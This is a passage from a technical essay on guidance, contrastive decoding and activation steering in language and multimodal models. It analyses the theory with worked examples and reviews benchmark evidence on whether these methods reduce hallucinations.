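where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution from the previous section, for a single token. As with pictures, Bayes' rule makes the ratio in brackets a measure of how strongly the token points to the prompt. A token that would be surprising without the document gets a boost, whether or not it is a correct answer to the question. In contrastive decoding the ratio compares two models, so it has no such reading. It favours text that is typical of the large model and untypical of the small one.

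Guidance is easier to set up for text than for images in one respect. An image network needs special training to work without its label, but a language model has already learned to continue text fragments that start anywhere, so Sanchez and colleagues could just delete the prompt. They could also replace it with a negative prompt, which describes what the output should move away from.

| Method | Better prediction | Worse prediction | Strength |
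|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, original | Large model | Small model | No setting |
| Contrastive decoding, later form | Large model | Small model | β |
| DoLa | Final layer | Early layer | No setting |
| Context-aware decoding | With the document | Without the document | α |
| Guidance for text | With the prompt | Without the prompt | γ = 1 + α |

The family now includes visual contrastive decoding, which Wang and colleagues describe as comparing a model's prediction from a picture with its prediction from a distorted copy. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other methods that take the worse prediction from a pruned copy of the model or use its retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from the input. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined the rule for text guidance with the plausibility constraint to make chat models obey their system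 prompts (a developer's standing instructions), and found that the constraint gave modest gains. Language models rarely run with guidance outside research, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026).

### How one error replaces another

To see what the strength does, suppose a user asks how many World Cups Argentina has won and supplies a document listing 1978, 1986 and 2022. Suppose also that the model can choose from only three tokens: A is "Three", the right answer; B is "Two", the model's outdated answer; and C is "1986", which appears in the document but doesn't answer the question.

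With the document, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. Without it, they are 0.20, 0.792 and 0.008. The document therefore makes A 2.5 times as likely and B a little over half as likely. C is still rare, but the document makes it five times as likely, the largest relative gain.

Context-aware decoding multiplies each probability by its ratio raised to the power α, then rescales. At α = 1, A gets 0.50 × 2.5 = 1.25, B gets 0.46 × 0.58 = 0.27 and C gets 0.04 × 5 = 0.20. Dividing each by their total gives the second row of this table. The last two columns show the results with the plausibility constraint applied first.

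| α | A (right) | B (old belief) | C (rare, wrong) | A, with constraint | B, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate guidance helps here, with the right answer peaking at about 75% near α = 1.5. Beyond that, the old error keeps shrinking but the new one grows faster, and at α = 5 the model is wrong more often than with no guidance. A test that only checked whether the model had stopped saying "Two" would miss the shifted error, "1986", and show steady improvement up to a perfect score.

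"Three" ranks first even without guidance, so under greedy decoding, guidance can only harm the answer to this question. It has no visible effect until α reaches about 3.6, when "1986" overtakes "Three" and the answer becomes wrong.

The constraint prevents that failure by removing C, whose probability of 0.04 is just below the threshold of 0.05 (a tenth of 0.50). A then gets nearly all the probability, which is the right outcome for a question with one correct answer. But if A and B were two good ways to continue a story, guidance at α = 5 would have eliminated one of them, much as it eliminated the dogs on distant lawns.

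C also narrowly missed the threshold. With a probability of 0.06 it would have passed, and strong guidance would then have favoured it over the right answer. The calculation also doesn't depend on which token is true. If C had been the right answer, a fact the model had barely picked up from the document, strong guidance would have corrected the model's answer, but the plausibility constraint would have blocked the correction.

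### From one token to a whole text

For a single token, the theory fits language models better than it fits image generators. Because the vocabulary is finite, the softmax can compute the tilted probability of every token, and the sampler draws from the exact distribution that guidance targets. Each such choice lies on the frontier that Metzer and colleagues derived for images. On a test like POPE, this result covers the entire answer, which is a single "yes" or "no".

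Longer answers are different. Write x₁x₂…x_T for a text and c for the prompt. At each step, guidance of strength w picks the next token with probability

g(x_t | prefix) = p(x_t | prefix, c) × [p(x_t | prefix, c) / p(x_t | prefix)]^w / Z(prefix)

where the prefix is everything written so far. The normaliser Z(prefix) is the sum of the numerator over the vocabulary, and it depends on the prefix because both predictions do. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole text:

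g(text) = p(text | c) × [p(text | c) / p(text)]^w / [Z(start) × Z(x₁) × Z(x₁x₂) × …]

The tilted distribution over whole texts has the same numerator but divides it by the same constant for every text, while the divisor here is a product that varies from text to text. The two distributions can agree only if that product is the same for every text, which it generally isn't.

Sanchez and colleagues missed this. They wrote that the product of the guided token probabilities is proportional to the tilt of the whole text, which wrongly treats the normalisers as constants. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the mistake. It notes that diffusion guidance does not generally sample from the tilted distribution, but states in the same passage that token-by-token guidance does.

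The normalisers determine the direction of the error. Z(prefix) is 1 where the predictions with and without the prompt agree, and larger where they disagree. (By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least w times the KL divergence between them.) The whole-text tilt would favour an opening that leads to a point where the document strongly affects the next prediction, such as "Argentina has won" when a number comes next. Token-by-token guidance doesn't raise the probability of that opening on account of what follows it.

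*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small numerical example. It uses low-temperature sampling, which is the same as guidance away from a uniform prediction, one that gives every token the same probability. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every text is two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9. After b, both tokens are equally likely.

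At w = 1, guidance multiplies each probability by its ratio to 0.5. For the first token, a gets 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and b gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the guided text begins with b 30.8% of the time. The whole-text tilt also multiplies these weights by the normaliser of the next step, which is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 after a and 1 after b. The weights become 1.18 and 0.32, so only 21.3% of texts begin with b. Token-by-token guidance chooses b too often because it doesn't account for how uncertain every continuation of b is.

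Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved the general version of this for temperature and called the opposite belief "a common misconception". Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could follow a token and then raises the sum to a power, whereas the whole-text version raises each text's probability to that power before adding.

The same mismatch explains why diffusion models miss their target. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* shows that, for a noisy image, the correct weight is the average, over all the clean images it might become, of a power of each one's match to the prompt. Guidance uses the power of the average match instead. A half-written sentence is like a noisy image in this respect, since it too could end in many ways. Suppose half the endings of one sentence match the prompt with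 probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, while every ending of another matches with probability 0.5. At w = 1 the power is 2. The average of the squares is 0.41 for the first sentence and 0.25 for the second, so the whole-text target favours the first. The square of the average is 0.25 for both, so guidance treats them alike. (For text this assumes that the two predictions are consistent with each other under Bayes' rule, as a real model's are only approximately.)

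The exactness for one token comes from generating tokens in order, not from using tokens instead of pixels. Diffusion models can also generate tokens, by gradually filling in a masked sequence. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) computed the result for a small case and found that guided samples departed from the tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength.

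### How much the gap matters

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related gap on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The researchers gave it the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two predictions to find people who fit both. They generated 200 completions and scored each one in two ways. For the token-level score, they multiplied and normalised the probabilities at every step. For the whole-string score, they multiplied the probabilities of the finished completions and normalised once.

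To see which score captured the intended meaning, they compared both with the probability GPT-2 gives the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string score and 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the token-level score. The token-level score was too high for "a great guy." and too low for "Carl Sagan." It is high for completions that start with "a" because that word is a likely start under both prompts, even though few such completions name someone who fits both.

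This striking result comes from one toy experiment that multiplies two predictions. Guidance instead divides one prediction by another, so the gap for a truthfulness method could be larger or smaller. I know of no reason it should vanish, but it's unclear whether the gap would make answers more or less truthful, because the whole-text tilt doesn't aim at truth either.

The whole-text target is hard to reach in any case. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that normalising one token takes N terms for a vocabulary of N, while a sequence of L tokens could take N^L. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 20-token answer, that is about 10⁹⁴ terms. Li and colleagues likewise found their whole-text objective for contrastive decoding intractable, so they scored tokens one at a time instead.

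Karan and Du propose an approximate sampler that repeatedly rewrites a text from a random point onward and accepts or rejects each new version according to the probability of the whole text. With enough repetitions, its output converges to the target. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that such samplers miss their target with realistic amounts of computation.

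Diffusion models can also revise their work, unlike language models. A diffusion model adjusts the entire picture at each step, so small pushes can build up. A language model chooses each token once, so pushes do not build up in the same way within a token, but a bad choice becomes part of the prefix, and both predictions then depend on it. Park and colleagues describe this problem in image generators that work token by token, from top to bottom. If the prompt asks for four bags and the model has already drawn five handles, it cannot correct the count later.

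Those generators are a useful test of the comparison because they make pictures with the same guidance rule that Sanchez and colleagues use for text. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models with greedy decoding, noting that explanations based on the diffusion process don't directly apply to them. Without guidance, a prompt for a glass bowl of oranges produced a nearly solid block of colour. When the researchers ranked tokens only by the difference between the two predictions, the pictures became excessively complicated. Ordinary guidance, which falls between these extremes, produced a normal picture.

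The blocks of colour came from repetition. Zhou and colleagues filled the first fifth of a picture with copies of one token and let the models continue. That token made up 55% to 75% of the remaining tokens with the prompt and 52% to 75% without it. Since the predictions with and without the prompt share this bias, subtracting one from the other removes much of it. Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a simple one-layer network, that the bias can arise in a well-trained model because most of an ordinary picture is plain background. In that setting, unguided greedy decoding repeats the background forever, and a moderate guidance strength recovers the correct picture exactly.

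This supports the idea behind contrastive decoding, that subtraction can remove an error two predictions share. But there are two reasons for caution in applying the comparison to text. Language models write good text without guidance, as Zhou and colleagues remark, so text has no equally large shared error to remove. DoLa and the original contrastive decoding also rank the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint by the difference alone, and ranking that way spoiled the pictures.

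### Steering the activations

Inside a language model, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer adds to twice. First, attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result. Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes the output of a few of the heads. Li and colleagues, who introduced ITI, are a different group from the one that introduced contrastive decoding.

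They began with 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded each head's output at the last token of the answer. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Most probes did little better than guessing. The best one, for a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time on pairs it had not been trained on.

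ITI keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the rest alone. At every token, it changes the output of each chosen head to

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is a unit vector pointing from false towards true, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so the strength α is measured in standard deviations. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying a range of settings.

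Two obvious choices for θ are the direction the probe learned, which best separates true answers from false ones, and the difference of means, which is the average output for true answers minus the average for false ones. These can point in quite different directions. Suppose true and false answers differ by one unit on each of two measurements, but the second is three times as noisy. Because of that noise, the best classifier gives the second measurement only a ninth of the weight. Shifting along the classifier's direction therefore hardly changes the second measurement, while shifting along the difference of means changes both equally, which matches how true and false answers actually differ.

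In the ITI experiments, the difference of means worked better than the probe's direction. With each direction at its own best strength, the difference of means raised the product of truth and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's direction raised it to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%. Li and colleagues used the difference of means in their other experiments unless they stated otherwise. ITI therefore usually steers along the difference of means, at locations chosen with probes.

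Most other steering methods change the residual stream directly, without probes. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the main variants. Activation addition takes the difference between the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition averages that difference over many pairs. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average of one class of examples from the average of another. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows the usual procedure in one experiment. It takes the average activation at layer 40 for one type of response, subtracts the average for all others, scales the result to length one, and adds α times that vector at every token. It uses greedy decoding and includes a run at α = 0, so that any change from that run can be attributed to the vector.

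### Why steering has no matching theory

The simplest steering methods add the same vector regardless of the question. In ITI, the shifts to all the chosen heads in a layer add up to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that this vector could be written permanently into the model's bias terms, and they released a version of LLaMA 2 edited this way. A contrastive method computes its adjustment at each step from two predictions, and the adjustment vanishes where they agree, while a constant vector stays the same size.

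The vector's effect on the output depends on where it is added. If it were added after the last layer, and we ignore the rescaling that most models apply there, it would shift each token's logit by a fixed amount proportional to α, because the vocabulary head is linear. Each token's probability would then be multiplied by a constant raised to the power α. This is a simple tilted distribution, so the image theory would apply to the token being predicted.

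In practice, these methods add the vector much earlier. Later attention heads and MLPs then transform it nonlinearly, so the effect on the output is roughly proportional to α only when α is small enough. Beyond that, no general formula gives the new token probabilities. As α grows, a token's probability could rise and then fall, or change abruptly. There is therefore no known target distribution to compare a steered model against, and no equivalent of the rule that the strength equals how much must be given up for the next unit of alignment.

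Moving activations in a straight line may also be the wrong way to steer. Li and colleagues found the best truth direction in a head, then trained a second probe at right angles to it. The second probe still did better than chance, so one direction doesn't capture everything the head encodes about truth. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a nonlinear method on two small models and reports that the method works best where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. On such a surface, moving far enough in a straight line leads to activations unlike any the model normally produces.

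The strength numbers aren't comparable either. An α of 1 in context-aware decoding is an exponent, while an α of 15 in ITI is a number of standard deviations along a particular direction. Even within ITI, the same α can have very different effects depending on the direction. At α = 20, steering along a random direction changed the model's next-token predictions by a KL divergence of 0.02, while steering along the difference of means changed them by 0.27. Comparing methods by that divergence would be fairer than comparing them by α.

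As Li and colleagues increased α, the product of truth and informativeness rose and then fell, much as image quality did in Ho and Salimans's experiments. The steering result describes only the models and questions Li and colleagues tested, and no theorem predicts where the peak will be for others.

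## Does contrastive decoding act on the errors, or on everything alike?

Contrastive methods assume that the amateur makes the expert's mistakes, only more strongly. If so, subtracting the amateur's prediction lowers the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. A benchmark score alone can't establish this selectivity, because a method that pushes every answer in the same direction also scores well if the model leaned too far the other way.

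The closest tests use models that answer questions about images. Human annotators have listed the objects in each picture, so researchers can check whether an answer is right and which way contrastive decoding moved it.

### Three ways to damage the input

In these methods, the amateur is the same model as the expert, but with a flawed input. They use the same formula as context-aware decoding, usually with α = 1 and a plausibility constraint of 0.1.

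Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the picture, which should make the model rely more on learned associations, such as expecting a fork wherever there is a plate. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction instead of noise. In *CONCOR*, for instance, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model that it was a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the picture and question unchanged, but passes only the visual tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer to the later layers. In Chen and colleagues' setup, it passes on 100 of the 576 visual tokens that LLaVA-1.5, the open model in most of these tests, produces for each picture.

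On POPE, the yes/no test for invented objects, each answer comes down to one number, the margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Contrast changes it to

expert margin + α × (expert margin − amateur margin)

Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" with a margin of 1 over "no". At α = 1, contrastive decoding changes the answer to "no" only if the amateur favors "yes" by more than 2, over twice the model's own margin. If the amateur instead favors "no" by 2, the margin for the wrong answer rises from 1 to 4.

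### More "yes" answers, true and false

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran the amateurs on their own to see which way they lean. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, on two image collections called COCO and GQA:

| | Share of "yes": COCO, random objects | Share of "yes": GQA, adversarial objects | Accuracy: COCO | Accuracy: GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
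| No contrast | 39.2% | 54.0% | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| SID | 42.3% | 57.8% | 87.9% | 79.9% |
| VCD's amateur alone | 28.2% | 41.3% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| SID's amateur alone | 23.6% | 43.1% | 79.0% | 74.2% |

The amateur models answered "yes" less often than the expert. They mostly missed objects that were present, but in theory, contrastive decoding works only if they hallucinate objects. Subtracting their predictions therefore pushed the model toward "yes". The correct share of "yes" answers on POPE is 50%, so this shift helped on the COCO questions, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" too often.

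Adding more noise makes the amateur in visual contrastive decoding (VCD) lean further toward "no". In *Before the Flip* (2026), a VCD amateur answered "yes" to 11.4% of questions after 500 steps of added noise and to 0.3% after 999. With the noisier amateur, raising the contrast strength α from 0 to 1 increased the model's share of "yes" answers from 42.1% to 57.8% and reduced its accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. F1 peaked at α = 0.25 and fell only from 84.7 to 84.4 over the full range, so the damage looks smaller in F1 than in accuracy.

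An amateur that answers "no" to nearly everything adds almost no information about the particular question. In the extreme case, its margin is −k for every question. The contrastive margin is then (1 + α) × expert margin + αk, which is positive whenever the expert margin is above −αk/(1 + α). The second run of the model therefore only lowers the threshold for answering "yes". With k = 2 and α = 1, the threshold on the expert margin falls from 0 to −1.

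Yin and colleagues used two sham methods to show that making a model more willing to answer "yes" is enough to score about as well as VCD. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random COCO questions, the shams scored 87.6% and 89.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, and VCD scored 88.6%. With the 13B model, the shams scored 90.2% and 90.0%, and VCD scored 89.2%.

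Accuracy alone doesn't show how contrastive decoding affects hallucinations, because it counts missed and invented objects equally as errors. Chen and colleagues report the two separately for 9,000 POPE questions on COCO, half of them about absent objects. With VCD, the model correctly identified about 100 more objects but also invented about 100 more. Accuracy went from 83.12% to 83.14%, while the number of invented objects rose by 28%.

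They also tested attentional vision calibration (AvisC), whose amateur keeps only the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and blanks out the rest. With AvisC, the model identified about 75 more real objects and hallucinated about 48 fewer than it did unguided. With SID, it hallucinated about 36 more than it did unguided, but it identified so many more real objects that its accuracy was slightly higher than with AvisC (84.7% versus 84.5%), so choosing between the two on accuracy would favor the method that hallucinates more.

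### What the plausibility constraint does by itself

Many papers compare these methods with sampling, which introduces a second source of apparent gains. Yin and colleagues give the example of asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether there is a cell phone in a picture that has none. The model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. At its usual setting, the plausibility constraint removes any answer with a probability below 9.12% here. That rules out "yes", so the answer is always right. The contrast plays no part in this improvement, and greedy decoding would also have answered "no".

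To see how much of the gain comes from this effect, they applied the constraint to ordinary sampling without contrast. On GQA's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.3% with the constraint and 76.4% with VCD, which includes the constraint. On the random COCO questions the figures were 83.6%, 85.4% and 87.8%, so the constraint explains less than half of VCD's gain there. VCD also raised the share of "yes" answers on those questions from 39.8% to 46.4%, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

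Captions have no "yes" to lean toward, so they test the constraint more cleanly. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, had three models describe 500 COCO images. The table gives CHAIR-S, here the percentage of captions with at least one invented object:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
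|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. On the two newer ones, the constraint alone closed more than 90% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, and adding a contrast undid most of that improvement. On LLaVA, SID did better than the constraint alone by 1.6 points, a difference too small to mean much on 500 captions. Yin and colleagues got a similar result when they used greedy decoding throughout. CHAIR-S rose from 21.6 without contrast to 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID.

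Bendre and colleagues say the constraint pulls sampling toward greedy decoding. They measured this on another set of 60 questions by dividing the number of distinct tokens that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 with no constraint, 0.41 at the usual threshold of 0.1, and 0.97 at a threshold of 1. At the usual threshold, the wording is still far from greedy, but two of the three models already get most of the improvement in CHAIR-S. A likely reason is that many invented objects come from the improbable tokens that even a loose constraint removes.

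They also kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers of the same average size and spread. With LLaVA, noise matched to VCD did better than VCD itself, with a CHAIR-S of 51.4 against 57.2. Noise matched to SID scored 51.5, against 51.8 for SID. The noise matched to VCD had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too little to change many choices, so that run was close to using the constraint alone. The comparison mainly suggests that VCD's adjustments did harm that random ones of the same size did not.

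### Can the contrast tell a false "yes" from a true one?

The contrast may still contain a useful signal, even if a constant push or a constraint gives better scores. Bendre and colleagues looked for one directly. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and kept those it answered "yes". The VCD run had 3,453 true "yes" answers and 257 false ones. For each, they computed the shift that contrast adds at α = 1, which is the expert's margin minus the amateur's.

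They then ranked the answers by how strongly the shift pushed them away from "yes". Their selectivity score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen true one. A shift unrelated to hallucination scores 0.5, and a perfectly selective one scores 1.

| | Selectivity AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift, false "yes" | Mean shift, true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further toward "yes" |
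|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift separated the two groups no better than chance and made almost every hallucination more confident. SID's shift separated them better but still made most hallucinations more confident. Only ICD made hallucinations less confident on average, but very slightly. The median margin of a "yes" answer was 3.16, so at ICD's average rate, it would take an α of about 19 to overturn a typical "yes".

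To check whether the test could detect a selective shift, the researchers built an artificial one that makes "yes" less likely when the object is probably absent, as judged by a probe trained to detect objects from the model's activations. This shift scored about 0.89. They also mixed small amounts of selective signal into VCD's shift, and the test detected a component 24 times smaller than VCD's average shift.

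Their explanation is that the amateur still represents the object. A probe on the expert's activations detected whether the object was present with an AUC of 0.958 as early as layer 8 of 32. Probes on the amateurs' final layer scored 0.940 for ICD, 0.799 for SID and 0.777 for VCD. If a fork in the picture adds 4 to the margin in both runs, subtracting one margin from the other removes the fork's contribution and leaves the effect of the damage, which is much the same whether or not there is a fork.

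This explains ICD well, since its amateur receives an intact image. It explains VCD less completely, because noise did destroy much of the signal in its amateur's image. But removing the image from the amateur's input altogether wouldn't fix the method. The amateur's output would then reflect only what the model predicts without the image, and that helps only if it predicts the same absent objects that the expert wrongly reports. When it predicts "no" instead, the contrast again lowers the threshold for answering "yes".

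Bendre and colleagues tested the effect of simply lowering the threshold for answering "yes" by adding one constant to every margin in place of the contrast. The best constant, +0.84, reached 86.86% on POPE, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. They chose that constant using the same questions, which gives it an advantage over methods at their default strength. A fairer comparison replaces each method's shifts with their average. This raised VCD to 86.48% and SID to 86.43%, and lowered ICD by only 0.11 points. For VCD and SID, varying the shift from question to question therefore made the answers worse, even though any information about the picture would have to be in that variation. A positive constant can never turn a "yes" into a "no", so none of its gain came from removing hallucinations.

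The selectivity scores and the layer-by-layer analysis come from one 7B model on one test. The caption results cover three models, but CHAIR recognises only 80 types of object. POPE scores also don't reward a method that, like SID, raises both true and false answers but raises the true ones more.

### When true and false objects compete

CONCOR is a test designed to give that credit. Chen and colleagues wrote a five-option question for each of 2,000 COCO images, with one object that is in the picture and four that are not. One picture contains a backpack, and the false options are a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink. People and dining tables often appear in such scenes, zebras almost never do, and the sink is a random choice. The model answers with a letter, and the researchers rotate the options so that each object appears once under every letter.

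To compute their measure, the contrastive grounding margin, they again subtract the amateur's logit from the expert's for each option. The margin is this difference for the true object minus its average over the false ones, so it is positive if the contrast favours the true object. They compute it before applying the plausibility constraint, so the constraint can't affect it. A push that raises all five options equally can't affect it either, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

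| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mean margin | Questions with positive margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

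These differences are large, yet Bendre and colleagues treat the methods as failing in much the same way. The margins also help explain why tripling α helped ICD and AvisC, which nearly always favour the true object, and hurt SID, whose mistakes are less frequent than VCD's but large. The ranking by mean margin was the same on two other image collections but less stable across models. On InstructBLIP-13B, ICD favoured the true object on only 5.6% of questions and cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models.

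Part of the disagreement between the two studies disappears if we look at the difference between the shifts Bendre and colleagues report for true and false "yes" answers. SID's average shift was 1.50 higher for true "yes" answers than for false ones, compared with 0.28 for VCD and 0.11 for ICD. This difference doesn't help on a yes/no question, because both groups move toward "yes", but it favors the true object on a five-option question, where only the difference between options counts.

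Their caption data can be read the same way. They counted how often the contrast raised the scores of real and invented objects, and found that both usually moved in the same direction. But adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the gap between the adjustments for real and invented objects matters more than their direction. Among the ten most likely candidates at each step, SID's adjustment was higher on average for real objects than for invented ones on all three models, by 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66. For VCD and ICD, the gap was always within 0.1 of zero. Both studies therefore suggest that SID's contrast contains some information about the picture and VCD's contains hardly any, but they disagree about ICD.

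A positive margin can also arise without any new information. Suppose the expert gives the true option a logit of 2 and a false one a logit of 1, and the amateur scores them equally. At α = 1, contrastive decoding doubles the gap, which raises the probability of the true option from 73% to 88%. The CONCOR correction is +1, but greedy decoding would have chosen the true option anyway. If the expert's logits had been reversed, the same doubling would have lowered the probability of the true option from 27% to 12%.

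Chen and colleagues sampled all their answers at temperature 1 and report no greedy baseline. Sharpening the distribution improves sampled answers, just as lowering the temperature does. Some of the gain from SID and AvisC may therefore come from the same shift toward greedy decoding that accounts for the caption results. The same may be true of AvisC's good result on POPE.

Running CONCOR with greedy decoding could settle the matter by showing whether AvisC's contrast favours the true object or the option the model wrongly preferred on the questions that greedy decoding gets wrong. If the contrast usually favours the true object, it adds information that the expert's ranking does not reflect. If it usually favours the wrong option, AvisC is mostly amplifying the model's existing preference.

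Even a real advantage at one token may not carry over to a whole caption. AvisC had the largest margin on CONCOR, but on AMBER, another captioning test, 48.0% of its captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% without contrast. SID and ICD lowered this to 39.0% and 40.2%. Chen and colleagues traced part of AvisC's problem to the text it had already written. The unguided model had a hallucination rate of 23.3% when it continued captions that AvisC had begun, and 21.3% when it continued its own.

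### Away from whatever the amateur says

Most of these results are consistent with contrastive decoding moving the model away from the answer it would give to a damaged input. On POPE, that answer is usually "no". For audio models, it is often a hesitation, and moving away from that can be useful.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*. (This is a different Lin from the lead author of TruthfulQA.) They used greedy decoding throughout, so reduced randomness in sampling can't explain their gains. Their best method for Qwen2.5-Omni removed the recording and used the model's prediction from the question alone as the worse prediction. This raised the model's average on a listening test from 69.6% to 82.7%. The same method raised DeSTA2.5-Audio only from 75.0% to 76.1% on that test, and lowered Audio Flamingo 3 from 75.0%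 to 73.9% on another.

How much contrastive decoding helps a model depends on the kinds of errors the model makes. Averaged over the two best methods, it corrected 41.2% of the answers in which Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly said there was no audio, and 34.2% of its guesses and refusals. It corrected only 22.8% of wrong answers with faulty reasoning and 19.1% of wrong answers asserted without reasons. The amateur, which gets no recording, tends to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry", so subtracting its prediction makes those openings less likely. When contrastive decoding changed the first token of a "no audio" answer, 56.0% of those answers became correct, compared with 10.5% when it didn't. For answers with faulty reasoning, changing the first token made almost no difference.

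Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were bare assertions. Contrastive decoding acted selectively, correcting 17.6% of the model's wrong answers and spoiling 6.2% of its right ones. But at these rates, a model that is right 75% of the time would gain 4.4 points of accuracy from the corrections and lose 4.7 from the new errors.

Contrastive decoding also does harm when the model should decline to answer. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used photographs and questions from blind people, including 166 questions that could not be answered from the photograph. LLaVA-Mistral declined to answer 25.3% of these with greedy decoding, but only 6.0% with visual contrastive decoding (VCD). For Qwen2.5-VL, the figure fell from 23.5% to 12.7%.

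Telling the model to abstain when unsure only partly solves this. With a noisy picture, the amateur responds to that instruction more strongly than the expert does, so the subtraction lowers the score for abstaining too much. When an abstention and a specific answer both passed the plausibility constraint, the amateur favoured abstention more than the expert did in about three-quarters of cases. In one example, LLaVA-Mistral failed in all ten attempts to identify a photograph of beef carpaccio, so the right response was to abstain, but VCD with the instruction answered "Toast".

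### What is known about text-only methods

Much of this evidence doesn't apply to text. The drift toward "yes" comes from models' outputs on damaged images, and nobody seems to have computed a selectivity score like the one from Bendre and colleagues for DoLa or context-aware decoding.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual errors that models make with high confidence, comes closest to testing whether contrastive decoding acts mainly on errors. It ran DoLa, which contrasts late and early layers, on 4,422 questions with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% fell from 324 to 297, or by 8.3%, while 97.1% of right answers stayed right. Some of those 27 errors may still be wrong but with a probability below 95%. If the model originally got more than about 930 questions right, or 21% of the total,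 the 2.9% of right answers it lost outnumber those 27 errors. DoLa may also have corrected some less confident errors, which this comparison leaves out.

Their analysis of another model, Mistral-7B, suggests why DoLa has trouble correcting confident errors. For confident answers, whether right or wrong, the gap between the top two logits stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers, then rose sharply to above 4. DoLa boosts whatever changes late, so it has little basis for boosting the right answers and not the wrong ones. The plausibility constraint also prevents correction by excluding every alternative to a token with a probability above 91%.

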